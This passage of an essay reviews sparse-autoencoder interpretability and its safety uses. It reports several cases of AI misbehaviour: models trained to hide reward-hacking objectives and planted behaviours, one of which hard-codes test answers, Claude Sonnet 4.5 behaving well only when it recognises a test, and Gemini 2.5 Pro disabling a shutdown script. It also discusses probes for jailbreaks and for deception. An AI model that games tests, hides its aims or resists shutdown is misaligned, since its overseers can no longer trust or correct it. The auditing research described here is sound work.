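Researchers have since found a partial remedy, the Matryoshka autoencoder, which contains several nested dictionaries. Training requires the first few latents, which form the smallest dictionary, to reconstruct the activations on their own, and each larger dictionary to do the same. A general latent in the smallest dictionary can't leave gaps for specific latents to fill, because the specific latents aren't in that dictionary. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that this design avoided absorption on artificial data where a standard autoencoder showed it. *Attribution-Guided Distillation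 of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that it substantially reduced both absorption and splitting on a standard set of tests with Gemma 2 2B.

*HiPACE* (2026) leaves a gap in the theory behind the remedy. It analyses an autoencoder whose smallest dictionary has a single latent, but has to assume that this latent lines up with the general feature. Under that assumption, activating a latent for a specific feature is worthwhile only when the penalty for one more active latent is smaller than α², where α is the size of the specific feature's contribution. Specific features whose α² is below the penalty drop out, even with the improved design.

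### No preferred set of units

Someone who wants a list of all features can choose any number of latents only if every large enough dictionary converges on the same list. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether this happens in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They called a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its units have no smaller parts).

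Researchers tested whether a smaller dictionary was complete by adding latents to it from a larger one, one at a time. If the reconstruction improved, the latent carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it got worse, the smaller dictionary already represented that information, which was now counted twice. New latents tended to have directions that weren't close to any in the smaller dictionary, so the researchers used closeness to classify the rest. In a dictionary of 1,536 latents for GPT-2 small, 657 were new compared with a dictionary of 768, including one that responds to the phrase "make sure".

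Some of the remaining latents resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary at once, which suggested that they were combinations. Lewis Smith had warned about this with his example of coloured shapes. It happens for the same reason as absorption. Representing a blue square with a single latent is sparser than using one for "blue" and another for "square", even if the two properties are independent. Only the larger dictionary has room for such combinations.

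Leask and colleagues then trained an autoencoder on another autoencoder's dictionary, looking for a smaller set of directions that could rebuild the directions of its 49,152 latents. With 2,304 directions, about four of them active per latent, they accounted for 55 per cent of the variance. The latent for Albert Einstein split into science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. As a check, they gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick the latent from five candidates. It chose correctly 73 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing.

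These results show that many latents have meaningful parts, but they don't establish that the parts are the real units. The smaller set leaves almost half the variance unexplained, and it comes from another autoencoder whose size the researchers also had to choose. The experiments covered only two small models. Leask and colleagues were unsure whether canonical units exist, and recommended choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

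Dictionaries of the same size can also differ. Training begins from random weights, and when several ways of dividing up the activations are about equally sparse and accurate, those weights can determine which one the dictionary learns. For example, when Bricken and colleagues compared two versions of their one-layer model, many latents for one had only an imperfect match among the latents for the other. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* notes that Matryoshka training doesn't guarantee the same useful latents from one run to the next, or at different levels of sparsity.

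Features with more than one dimension make counting even harder. In the July 2024 update, Olah admitted that the toy-model paper had conflated the claim that each feature is a single direction with the claim that features combine by addition and that a more intense feature is a longer vector in the same direction. He thought the second claim mattered much more, and that most interpretability work would need little change if the first proved false.

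Language models represent the days of the week on a circle, which satisfies the second claim because every point on the circle gives a direction with a fixed meaning. If midnight on Tuesday lies between Tuesday and Wednesday, there are infinitely many such directions and no reason to prefer any seven. A dictionary can only sample the circle, though a larger one will sample it more finely. This is compatible with the superposition hypothesis, because circles can overlap slightly, as single directions can. But the plan to list every feature requires a definite number of entries, which may not exist here.

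### The error that remains

The part of the activations that a dictionary fails to reproduce is harder to reconcile with the original picture. Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the reconstruction from their largest dictionary. By the measure that Bricken and colleagues had used, the dictionary recovered 98.2 per cent of the model's performance. Gao and colleagues thought this measure too flattering, so they estimated how much computing it would take to train a model that performs as badly as GPT-4 did with the reconstruction. It would take about 10 per cent of what GPT-4 had needed, so anyone who studied only the reconstruction would be studying a much weaker model.

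Would a large enough dictionary close the gap? Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to their results of the form

*L*(*n*, *k*) = *A*(*n*, *k*) + *B*(*k*)

where *L* is the share of the variance that remains unexplained, *n* is the number of latents and *k* the number active at a time. *A* shrinks as the dictionary grows, but *B* doesn't depend on *n*. With 128 active latents, their fitted values give an error of about 23 per cent for a dictionary of 16 million latents, and *B* makes up about 18 of those 23 points. If the curve holds, adding latents would never remove most of the error. Nobody has trained dictionaries large enough to confirm that.

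The researchers hadn't expected such a floor. They suggested that the activations might contain other kinds of structure or, in the extreme case, noise. If it were only noise, the dictionary would be missing nothing of interest. But according to Chanin and colleagues, Engels and colleagues found that some of the error in sparse autoencoders is not linearly decomposable. Some of what a dictionary misses therefore does not consist of further directions that a larger dictionary would pick up.

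Of all the defects, the nonlinear error comes closest to counting against the superposition hypothesis, which describes an activation vector as a sum of features that lie along directions. If the model used another kind of structure, the hypothesis would be incomplete. But the autoencoder could also be producing the error, as it did in the earlier example of three directions in a plane, where the encoder misjudged the strength of two active features even though it had exactly the right directions. Only a better encoder could show how much of the error in a real model comes from the encoder.

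### Superposition in layers, attention and weights

In the July 2024 update, Olah wrote that a year earlier he would have called superposition the most important open problem in the field. He now thought researchers had made very significant progress on it, and he saw five more obstacles to understanding a whole network. Templeton and colleagues had described several such obstacles in May.

Larger dictionaries can still miss features in superposition across layers. Training puts little pressure on a model to confine a feature to a single layer, so the model may compute part of it in layer 17 and the rest in layer 18. A dictionary for either layer captures only part of the feature. Templeton and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using the residual stream, which adds up the outputs of all earlier layers, but their method still misses whatever later layers add to the feature.

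Attention heads may also share work, as neurons do. In an experiment published on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's website for interpretability research, researchers trained a model with fewer than five heads to imitate five artificial attention patterns, each simple enough for one head. The resulting geometry strongly resembled that of the 2022 toy models. Dictionaries for activations don't undo this kind of superposition, because it lies in how the heads move information between tokens.

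The weights cause a more basic difficulty, which *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls a central issue. Suppose that feature A in one layer is meant to activate feature P in the next, and that feature B has nothing to do with P. If the directions of A and B have a dot product of 0.1, the weights that connect A to P also connect B to P at a tenth of the strength. A researcher can't tell from that value whether the model uses the connection, since B alone may be too weak to activate P. With 12 million latents in each of two layers, there are 144 trillion such values to judge. Even with a perfect dictionary, researchers who want to read circuits from the weights need a way to separate real connections from by-products of superposition.

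An ordinary sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a model but not the computation that produced them. A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input through a set of sparse latents, so it can stand in for the layer. Dunefsky and colleagues used transcoders to simplify a circuit in GPT-2 that compares two numbers. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of every later one, which is meant to handle features that the model spreads over several layers.

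Attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, show which latents influenced which others as a model processed a single prompt, and how these influences led to its output. If 300 latents are active in each of two layers, a researcher has 90,000 connections to consider, compared with 144 trillion for the whole dictionary. Connections from inactive latents, real or spurious, don't matter for that prompt. Olah and colleagues say that avoiding interference weights was their main reason for studying attribution graphs. But each graph explains the model's behavior on only one prompt. To explain its behavior in general, researchers have to return to the weights, which contain the interference.

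Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights, rather than its activations, into a sum of many smaller mechanisms, only a few of which are needed on any input. A mechanism can span several layers and combine neurons with attention heads, so superposition across layers poses no special problem. The method doesn't require features to be single directions, but it does assume that the network consists of separable mechanisms. An auditor who wanted to vouch for the whole model would still need to know that the list of mechanisms was complete.

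### Has anyone found every feature?

Nobody has published anything close to a complete list of features for a serious model. Anthropic and OpenAI both said their 2024 dictionaries fell far short, and each covered a single layer. Later work has improved dictionaries, chiefly by reducing absorption, but hasn't shown that any is complete.

Researchers also have no test for whether a dictionary is complete. They can search for London boroughs because they already know the boroughs, but an auditor worries most about features nobody has thought of. Adding latents from a larger dictionary can expose gaps in a smaller one, but it can't show that the larger one is complete. Low reconstruction error isn't enough either, because a dictionary can reconstruct activations perfectly without explaining them. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder could reconstruct every activation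 vector perfectly with one active latent at a time, by having a latent for every possible direction.

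## Whether dictionaries helped with safety work

In early 2025, three groups of researchers compared sparse autoencoder dictionaries with much simpler methods on practical tasks, such as spotting dangerous requests or making a model write about a chosen subject. The dictionaries usually did worse. Two of the groups shared members, so their results aren't fully independent, but the third reached a similar conclusion with different tests.

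### Spotting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They couldn't check a dictionary against the model's true features, so they reasoned that if dictionaries would ever help with ambitious goals, they should already make possible something that was hard before.

The task was to recognize prompts in which a user asks for help with something harmful. The researchers disguised some harmful prompts with jailbreaks, text meant to trick a model into complying. They also made some harmful-looking prompts innocent, for example by asking the model only to count the words in a dangerous request. They trained their classifiers on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other collections, with jailbreaks and disguises that had not appeared in training.

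The simple method was a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation vector, using weights fitted to labelled examples. The team scored each classifier by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on both its training prompts and new prompts of the same kind, and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones.

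No single latent could separate even the training prompts properly. A classifier using about 20 latents could, and it also did well on new prompts of the same kind, but it was clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted the opposite, expecting a classifier with a few meaningful inputs to ignore accidental patterns in the training data that a probe might pick up. Training the dictionaries further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

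The researchers also trained a linear probe on the dictionary's reconstruction of each activation vector instead of the vector itself. Because the reconstruction had lost information about harmful intent, this probe scored 0.0018 lower on familiar test prompts and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones.

### A hundred and thirteen more tasks

One task might have been a bad fit for dictionaries, so Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline made the front page. For each task, they picked the latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a classifier on them. They compared these classifiers with five standard methods applied directly to the model's activations.

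The researchers tested whether adding dictionary classifiers to the options would help a practitioner who tries several methods, keeps the one that does best on validation data and then uses it on new data. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would choose a dictionary classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would fall slightly. Dictionaries also brought no average improvement when the researchers cut the training data to as few as two examples or made one class rare. In direct comparisons with a linear probe, dictionaries did not help when the researchers corrupted some of the labels, and they often did worse when the test data differed from the training data.

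A latent that seemed to represent mentions of living rooms scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English sentences. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its score fell to 0.64, because it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. Someone who read only its description would probably have expected it to work in other languages.

Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for dictionary classifiers on a single data set. Kantamneni and colleagues thought this might come from a weak baseline. In their own basic comparison, dictionary classifiers won on 2.2 per cent of the data sets. The share rose to 19.6 per cent when the dictionary classifiers used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, but the competing probes still used only the last token. Once the probes could also use the whole text, the dictionaries' share fell to 8.7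 per cent. Two members of Kantamneni's team, who had wanted the dictionaries to win, wrote in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* that promising results for dictionaries had repeatedly disappeared when they built a stronger baseline.

There were a few exceptions elsewhere. Karvonen and colleagues, for instance, found that when labelled examples were scarce, switching off latents was the best way to stop a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns. Smith and colleagues considered such successes somewhat niche, because a dictionary is likely to capture a concept that simple.

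### Steering a model

Dictionaries might still be better for changing a model's behaviour than for classifying text. Steering means altering a model's activations while it writes, as Templeton and colleagues did when they made Claude 3 Sonnet add instead of multiply. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on 500 concepts, using two layers in each of two Gemma models. The concepts came from published descriptions of the dictionaries' latents, so every concept had a latent that supposedly matched it.

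A language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 separately for fluency, for following the user's instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a fluent and relevant answer that leaves out the concept scores zero. The researchers also tested how well most of the methods could detect the same concepts in text.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
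|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Difference in means is almost the simplest method possible. It takes the average activation vector of texts that contain the concept and subtracts the average for texts that don't. It beat the dictionaries at both tasks, but asking the model to include the concept steered it far better than either method.

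As the last two rows show, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 when Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to choose a latent instead of relying on published descriptions. Much of the dictionaries' trouble with detection therefore came from bad descriptions. Even the improved score, however, was barely higher than the 0.914 achieved by a classifier that only counted words.

The linear probe was one of the best detectors, but it steered worse than the latents. Detection requires a direction that separates the concept from everything that might be mistaken for it, but pushing the activations along that direction doesn't necessarily produce the concept.

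In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that these results understated how well dictionaries can work. They matched latents to the tags that users had put on posts in 11 online forums, such as "baseball" in a sports forum, and kept at most the 50 best matches in each forum. They also chose a separate steering strength for each latent. On several forums, the latents then steered about as well as LoRA had in the earlier work. However, the concepts were different and probably easier, since prompting also did better than before and still outperformed the latents. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with latents as "controlled damage" to a model, and see it as more useful for research than for products. Still, their result shows that well-chosen latents can have the effects their labels suggest.

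### Why a probe can win

A latent's encoder is a kind of linear probe, but it is trained differently. Researchers train an ordinary probe on labelled examples of the one concept they care about, whereas they train a dictionary to reconstruct every activation vector with few active latents. This objective does not reward the dictionary for having a latent for harmful intent.

A broad concept may involve many latents. Suppose the best direction for detecting harmful intent is an equal mixture of 100 latents' directions, all at right angles to one another. The closest direction that can be built from 20 of them has a cosine of √(20/100), or about 0.45, with the best one, where 1 would be a perfect match. A linear probe can use all 100 contributions at once. Absorption further weakens the dictionary by leaving gaps in what its general latents detect.

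Using the whole reconstruction doesn't solve the problem. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that a reconstruction contains less information than the original activation vector, so a classifier with access to the original can in principle always do at least as well. Dictionaries could still have done better in practice, because having fewer inputs can keep a classifier from learning chance patterns in a small data set. In the experiments, this advantage usually didn't outweigh the lost information.

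Smith and colleagues weren't sure what explained their result, but they suspected a mixture of three problems. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would have underperformed. The relevant latents might be missing or distorted. The dictionary might also have represented misleading patterns as cleanly as useful ones, so that choosing a few latents gave no protection against the misleading ones.

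A probe also works without undoing superposition. It needs only one direction along which the concept stands out, and if another feature often causes false alarms, training can tilt the direction away from it. Elhage and colleagues had warned in 2022 that superposition makes it unreliable to compare a model's activations with those on known examples of manipulation. The probe for harmful intent is similar to that check, and it worked almost perfectly on prompts chosen to be difficult. It could still fail on some inputs, but the result suggests that superposition was less of an obstacle to simple monitoring than they had feared.

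Deception may be harder to monitor because labelled examples are scarce, but early evidence doesn't favour dictionaries there either. Smith and colleagues mention that Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, tried both dictionaries and linear probes for detecting deceptive behaviour, and that the probes did better.

### Finding what nobody thought to look for

Peng and colleagues think the difference between acting on known concepts and discovering unknown ones reconciles the failures of dictionaries with their successes. In classification and steering, a researcher starts with a concept, so many other methods are available. A dictionary is more valuable for discovering concepts, such as which properties of a headline attract readers or what a model represents between the first and second lines of a poem. A probe doesn't help someone who doesn't know what to look for, but a dictionary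 supplies thousands of candidates that nobody had to think of beforehand.

In the DeepMind project, for example, Smith and colleagues looked for latents that separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. They were still preparing their data, and one of the best latents seemed to respond to question marks, which appeared only in the harmless collection because only it contained questions. They removed this difference and others like it before comparing the dictionary with a linear probe. Removing them helped both methods, so the comparison did not measure the dictionary's most useful contribution, which was exposing a flaw in the data.

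Simpler methods can sometimes make such discoveries too. Kantamneni and colleagues examined a data set meant to distinguish human writing from ChatGPT's. They noticed, through a latent for punctuation, that ChatGPT's texts were more likely to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. They then ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that punctuation activated it most strongly as well. A dictionary can still divide the difference between two classes into several patterns, whereas a probe gives only one direction to inspect.

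Dictionaries can also help remove a pattern that nobody has suitable labels for. Marks and colleagues (2024) used latents to find and remove gender bias in a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies. A researcher who finds the latents for gender can switch them off without collecting data in which gender and profession vary separately. This is an advantage over a probe, but it depends on the researcher finding all the latents involved.

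The distinction between known and unknown concepts convincingly explains why some tests went badly, but it is a less complete case for dictionaries. Movva, one of the paper's two lead authors, also led the work on headlines that the paper counts among its main successes. Finding one interesting concept is also much easier than finding the one that matters for safety.

### Auditing games

The auditing game that Olah's team played in 2019 offers a more direct test. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to conceal this objective when questioned. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective.

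Dictionary latents were only one of the tools in this game. Researchers could also get the model to write the user's next message instead of its own, which sometimes brought out things it had learned not to reveal as an assistant. Since the teams could combine several sources of evidence, their success doesn't show how much the dictionary contributed. Anthropic has also used latents to audit new models before release. These are models that people will actually use, but nobody knows in advance what hidden behaviors they might have, so the audits can't measure what a tool misses.

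In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger, repeatable version of the game. They trained 56 variants of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess it. The behaviours included secretly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, then investigated each variant 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each attempt.

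The agent found the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of attempts with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58 per cent with the best tool. That tool used another language model to write many text openings and had the target model continue them outside the usual chat format, so it needed no access to the target's activations. Sparse autoencoders provided "little benefit" on any type of target. Tools that examine the model's internals helped on average with the easiest group of targets, but made the agent slightly worse on models trained more strongly against confessing.

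The one striking success involved models that criticized proposals to regulate AI whenever a conversation turned to specific legislation. With one version of these models, the agent noticed the behavior in one of 16 attempts without a dictionary and in eight with a dictionary. The active latents were related to AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to question the model about policy. But with each of two tools that didn't look inside the model, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts.

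Sometimes the dictionary provided a useful latent that the agent failed to follow up. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the test cases. Its active latents included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked only general questions about puzzles and code. A better investigator might have found the cheating, so the low score isn't entirely due to the dictionary. The dictionary also came from another company, which had built it for the original Llama model, so it might have lacked latents for whatever the extra training added.

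This counts against the idea that dictionaries are best at finding unknown concepts, because an auditing game involves finding something unknown. It doesn't refute the idea, because the researchers had instilled the behaviours through narrow training, and Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that models might develop worrying behaviour in a more diffuse way. But if dictionaries have a large advantage in discovery, it should have been easier to see here.

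### What the comparisons say about the 2023 promise

Feature enumeration was meant to rule out unwanted properties in a model, and none of these tests measured whether it could. Even an accurate probe for harmful intent can't rule out a preference for Russian interests. In principle, a complete dictionary could do worse than other methods on every test described here and still support the safety argument.

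A lack of practical uses also doesn't prove that the plan was failing. The DeepMind team's motivating argument, that dictionaries should be judged by their current usefulness, is reasonable for a tool that should improve gradually. But a list meant to show that nothing is missing gains most of its value when it is nearly complete. A dictionary with half of a model's features might be poor at every task and still be a step towards the goal, although it would be hard to tell such progress from failure.

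The results do count against two assumptions that the plan requires an auditor to make. The first is that a latent covers what its description suggests, but the living-room latent failed when the language changed. The second is that whatever the dictionary leaves out is unimportant, but in the DeepMind experiment it left out information about harmful intent that mattered mainly for unfamiliar prompts. Better dictionaries than those of 2024 and 2025 may not have these defects. However, the defects occurred in concepts that researchers could check, and an auditor would have to rely on the dictionary for concepts that nobody had thought to check.

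### Looking inside without a dictionary

Some newer methods do not need a dictionary. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions in ordinary language about another model's activations. In the tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, it was one of the two most useful tools that look inside a model. The agent found the hostility to regulation in 14 of 16 attempts with the oracle, compared with eight with the dictionary.

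An oracle receives the activation vector directly, so researchers don't have to divide it into features first. The features may still be in superposition, but the oracle can learn to pick out the relevant ones, much as a probe does. However, researchers then have to rely on a description from another neural network that they don't fully understand. Olah had the same worry about letting AI systems read a list of features, and with an oracle there is no list to check the description against.

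*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) introduced another method, the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (Bownds, 2026) says the lens measures the causal effect of activations on a model's later outputs, averaged over many contexts, to identify concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize".

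On this description, the lens starts from what the model might say. It doesn't require researchers to find the sparsest way to rebuild an activation vector or to decide how many features a model has. Superposition could still make the results less clear, since activations that lead to different words can overlap, but researchers can use the lens without first removing it.

The lens also has a narrower aim than a complete dictionary. The researchers argue that the concepts it finds are a small, privileged part of a model's processing, available for reporting and deliberate reasoning, while most of the processing is automatic. In *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic compared this to the difference between consciously planning a shopping trip and making the adjustments that keep the body upright. If a model were considering a deceptive plan in that privileged part, the lens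 might reveal it before the model wrote anything. But the lens could miss a tendency to deceive that worked automatically, like posture or the tacit rules of the chess program in Lewis Smith's example.

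## Whether the safety claim was narrowed or postponed

In May 2023, Olah hoped that a complete set of features might one day let researchers support a claim like "a model will never lie". Nobody has such a set. Some interpretability researchers now describe more modest goals, while others still hope for much the same thing at a later date.

Researchers narrow a safety claim when they promise a weaker property, cover fewer behaviours or express less confidence, and postpone it when they promise the same property on a new condition or for a later date. Suppose a researcher used to say "we will show that this model never lies". Changing that to "we will catch most of its lies" narrows the claim, while changing it to "we will show that it never lies, once we have also dealt with attention layers" postpones it. One statement can both narrow and postpone a claim. A claim that keeps gaining conditions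 and never gets a date is hard to tell apart from an abandoned one.

The baseline for the safety claim is the toy-model paper of September 2022 together with Olah's essay, which was more tentative and added scalability as a second condition. So the claim had already been narrowed and postponed a little before anyone had convincing results from dictionary learning.

Later statements come from different people, so the comparison is less direct. If a team at Google promises less than Olah did, that is evidence about the field, but it doesn't mean Olah has withdrawn his claim.

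### What Anthropic said

Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* appeared in March 2023, two months before Olah's essay. It listed mechanistic interpretability among the research directions the company was most excited about, along with better ways to supervise AI systems and the study of how models learn and generalize. So even when hopes for a complete list of features were high, Anthropic wasn't planning to rely on interpretability alone. Narrowing the interpretability claim would therefore weaken the company's overall plan less than it would weaken the argument of 2022.

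In January 2024, three months after the results on the one-layer model, Anthropic's interpretability team chose three areas of work for the coming months. In the same update, the team raised a doubt about this list. Before turning to language models, it had tried dictionary learning on tiny networks that recognize handwritten digits, with 16 to 64 neurons per layer. Many latents had a clear meaning, such as one way of drawing a particular digit. But the reconstruction error had no bend to mark the right number of features. Getting a small error required either about as many latents as images in the data set or many active latents on each image.

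The team saw the same pattern in language models. It kept finding interpretable features but had no clear evidence that they were the "true features" or that it had "found all of them". It also left open whether features were anything more than a useful abstraction. The team was setting out a research plan and its doubts, so it neither narrowed nor postponed the safety claim. But a safety claim that depends on listing every feature fails if there is no definite set of features to list.

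Olah's note in Anthropic's July 2024 update is the clearest case of postponement. He still wanted a mechanistic understanding of whole networks, but he now listed five further hurdles that researchers would have to clear first. He still had good reason to be optimistic, because superposition had made it hard even to start on later problems, while the new hurdles didn't necessarily block one another, so researchers could work on them in parallel.

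The same update also begins to narrow the claim. If the rarest features stayed out of reach, as Olah feared, researchers might have to study them indirectly. They would then never have a complete list of features, and any claim based on such a list would have to be limited to the common ones.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was the first of these writers to give dates, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He wanted something like a brain scan for models, with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei also said he would "bet strongly" on a true "MRI for AI" within five to ten years.

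This claim is narrower than Olah's in what it promises. Olah had stressed that safety depends on the worst case, and a tool that detects most problems can miss the worst one. A doctor can use an MRI scan without knowing every cell in the body, but a clear scan doesn't prove the patient is healthy. Amodei accordingly expected developers to combine such scans with other techniques, scanning a model, treating the problem and scanning again. In other respects he promised more than Olah had. He sounded much more confident, and his scan would also cover weaknesses to jailbreaks and a model's general strengths and weaknesses. He kept one universal claim, though only as a possibility, that looking inside models might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks.

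Amodei didn't explain why he moved from "never" to "most", but it may be because Anthropic had found only a small share of a model's concepts. It had identified over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and he believed that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. Thirty million is 3 per cent of a billion. He was confident because researchers had recently begun to trace circuits in large models and several teams had succeeded in Anthropic's auditing game.

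He also worried that AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, several years before the scan he expected. He therefore asked for more research, rules requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, and export controls on chips. The controls might give democracies a lead, and they could use part of it to work on interpretability.

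The 2027 goal is at least specific enough to test. The AuditBench experiments of 2026, in which dictionaries helped little, came close to doing so. But they covered planted behaviours and only some of the available tools, so they don't settle whether Anthropic will meet its goal.

### Giving up on high reliability

Neel Nanda, by then at Google DeepMind, narrowed the claim openly. He had once believed that interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards against deceptive AI. In May 2025 he argued that no current line of research, in interpretability or elsewhere, would produce such safeguards for superintelligent systems. He suggested a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough standard for high reliability.

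Some of his reasons were about superposition and the errors that dictionaries introduce, but most would apply even without superposition. Researchers have no ground truth to check their explanations against. A capable model might learn to organize its computations in ways that interpretability tools can't read. Proving that something is absent is also very hard, and Nanda didn't know whether understanding 99 per cent of a model would be enough, or 99.99 per cent. He was more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned, since one convincing example would be enough.

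Nanda thought people had been too quick to conclude that interpretability must be better than behavioural tests because those tests were weak. Both could fail, but if they failed in different cases, using both would catch more. Probes that need little compute could watch a model all the time and trigger a more resource-intensive check when they found something suspicious. Nanda first presented his argument as a reply to Amodei, then corrected himself, because Amodei hadn't quite said that interpretability was the only reliable path.

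When Wiblin interviewed Nanda that July, Wiblin introduced Nanda's message as a warning that the most ambitious vision of the field was "probably dead". Nanda had left one exception, saying he didn't feel able to predict what thousands of AI systems doing interpretability research might discover. A small part of the original hope therefore remains as a postponed claim, which depends on other AI systems doing the work.

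### The pragmatic turn

In December 2025, Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its goal. The team would now choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, try the simplest methods first, and measure progress on proxy tasks, which are tests on current models that stand in for the real goal. Lewis Smith, who had questioned whether features fully describe a network, was a co-author.

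Their main example came from Anthropic. When researchers there ran their usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, they found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to zero. The model had become good at recognizing tests and behaved well to pass them. When a team led by Jack Lindsey subtracted the direction in the model's activations that represented being tested, the rate rose to roughly 8 per cent. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and dictionaries did no better. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change of strategy, Nanda (2025) used the same case to argue for simple methods.

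The DeepMind team admitted that the alignment tests were contrived. The subtraction might have caused some of the bad behaviour instead of revealing it, though the team doubted this. Even so, the work is a good example of how a narrower claim can be useful, because the researchers didn't need to understand most of the model to discover that a reassuring test result was wrong. They couldn't have used the same method to show that a model would never misbehave.

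Some of the team's work didn't involve looking inside a model. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script meant to shut it down, the researchers read its written reasoning. The model seemed confused about whether to finish its maths problems or allow the shutdown. When they changed the instructions to say that shutdown came first, the model always complied. The team now counts such work as part of its job, so it has a broader goal but promises less about any one model.

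The researchers gave several reasons for the change. Current models behave in ways worth studying directly, such as recognizing when they are being tested, which earlier models hardly did. They also work through long chains of reasoning and use other software, which makes their algorithms much more complicated. Dictionaries still leave a significant error that shows no sign of disappearing. And when researchers disable one part of a network, other parts may compensate, so the experiment can mislead them about what the first part does.

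The team suspects that networks have some readable structure and a long tail of messy special rules, and is content to ignore the tail or put limits on its effects. That is a sensible way to learn about a model's main tendencies, but the 2022 argument was meant to cover the tail too, because a rare danger could be there.

Asked whether they were just giving up, the researchers answered, "Maybe? In a strictly technical sense yes". They added that they didn't need near-complete reverse-engineering to make advanced AI go well, and that others should continue with it as one bet among several. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimated that 30 to 60 people were working full-time on pragmatic interpretability. Its list of names included Amodei, so the boundary between the two camps is not very strict.

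### The defence of full understanding

A few days later, Leo Gao of OpenAI, who had led the work on GPT-4's dictionary, defended the older goal in a personal essay, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He wanted to understand neural networks fully, partly because future AI may look very different from current models. He argued that someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to know when it will stop working. He compared this kind of understanding to a debugger, which can reveal wrong assumptions that a programmer would never have thought to test.

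Gao pointed to progress since 2022, when Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small chooses between two names. Their circuit contained over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 in total, and left out the MLP layers. Gao's team could now explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the team had trained models from scratch to be easier to interpret. This approach is closer to the route Anthropic abandoned in 2023 than to dictionary learning, and Gao could only guess that it would extend to existing models.

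He acknowledged that every existing method scored zero on the strictest tests his team could think of, so researchers had to use weaker ones. He saw an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's small language model from 2018, as a realistic next step. He wrote that full understanding "might not even be possible", but that the potential benefit justified the attempt.

By the definitions above, Gao postponed the goal of full understanding. He kept the goal, set out stages toward it and gave no date. He hoped full understanding would make safety methods more likely to keep working, or at least give warning before they failed, but he didn't repeat the promise that it would show what a model will never do.

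One reader thought the ambitious goal would have to narrow once anyone made it precise. No person can hold all the details of a large model in mind, so researchers might instead try to answer any particular question about it, given enough time. But a perfect answer would still require accounting for the whole model, to show that nothing elsewhere in it could make the answer wrong. If researchers settled for good but imperfect arguments, the reader saw little reason to call the project ambitious rather than pragmatic.

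Another reader defended the distinction, arguing that developers who use a simple signal of bad behaviour to correct a model may train it to hide the signal. A deeper understanding might be more robust against this, and would also help developers fix the cause of the behaviour. That is a real advantage, though nobody has yet shown it in a large model.
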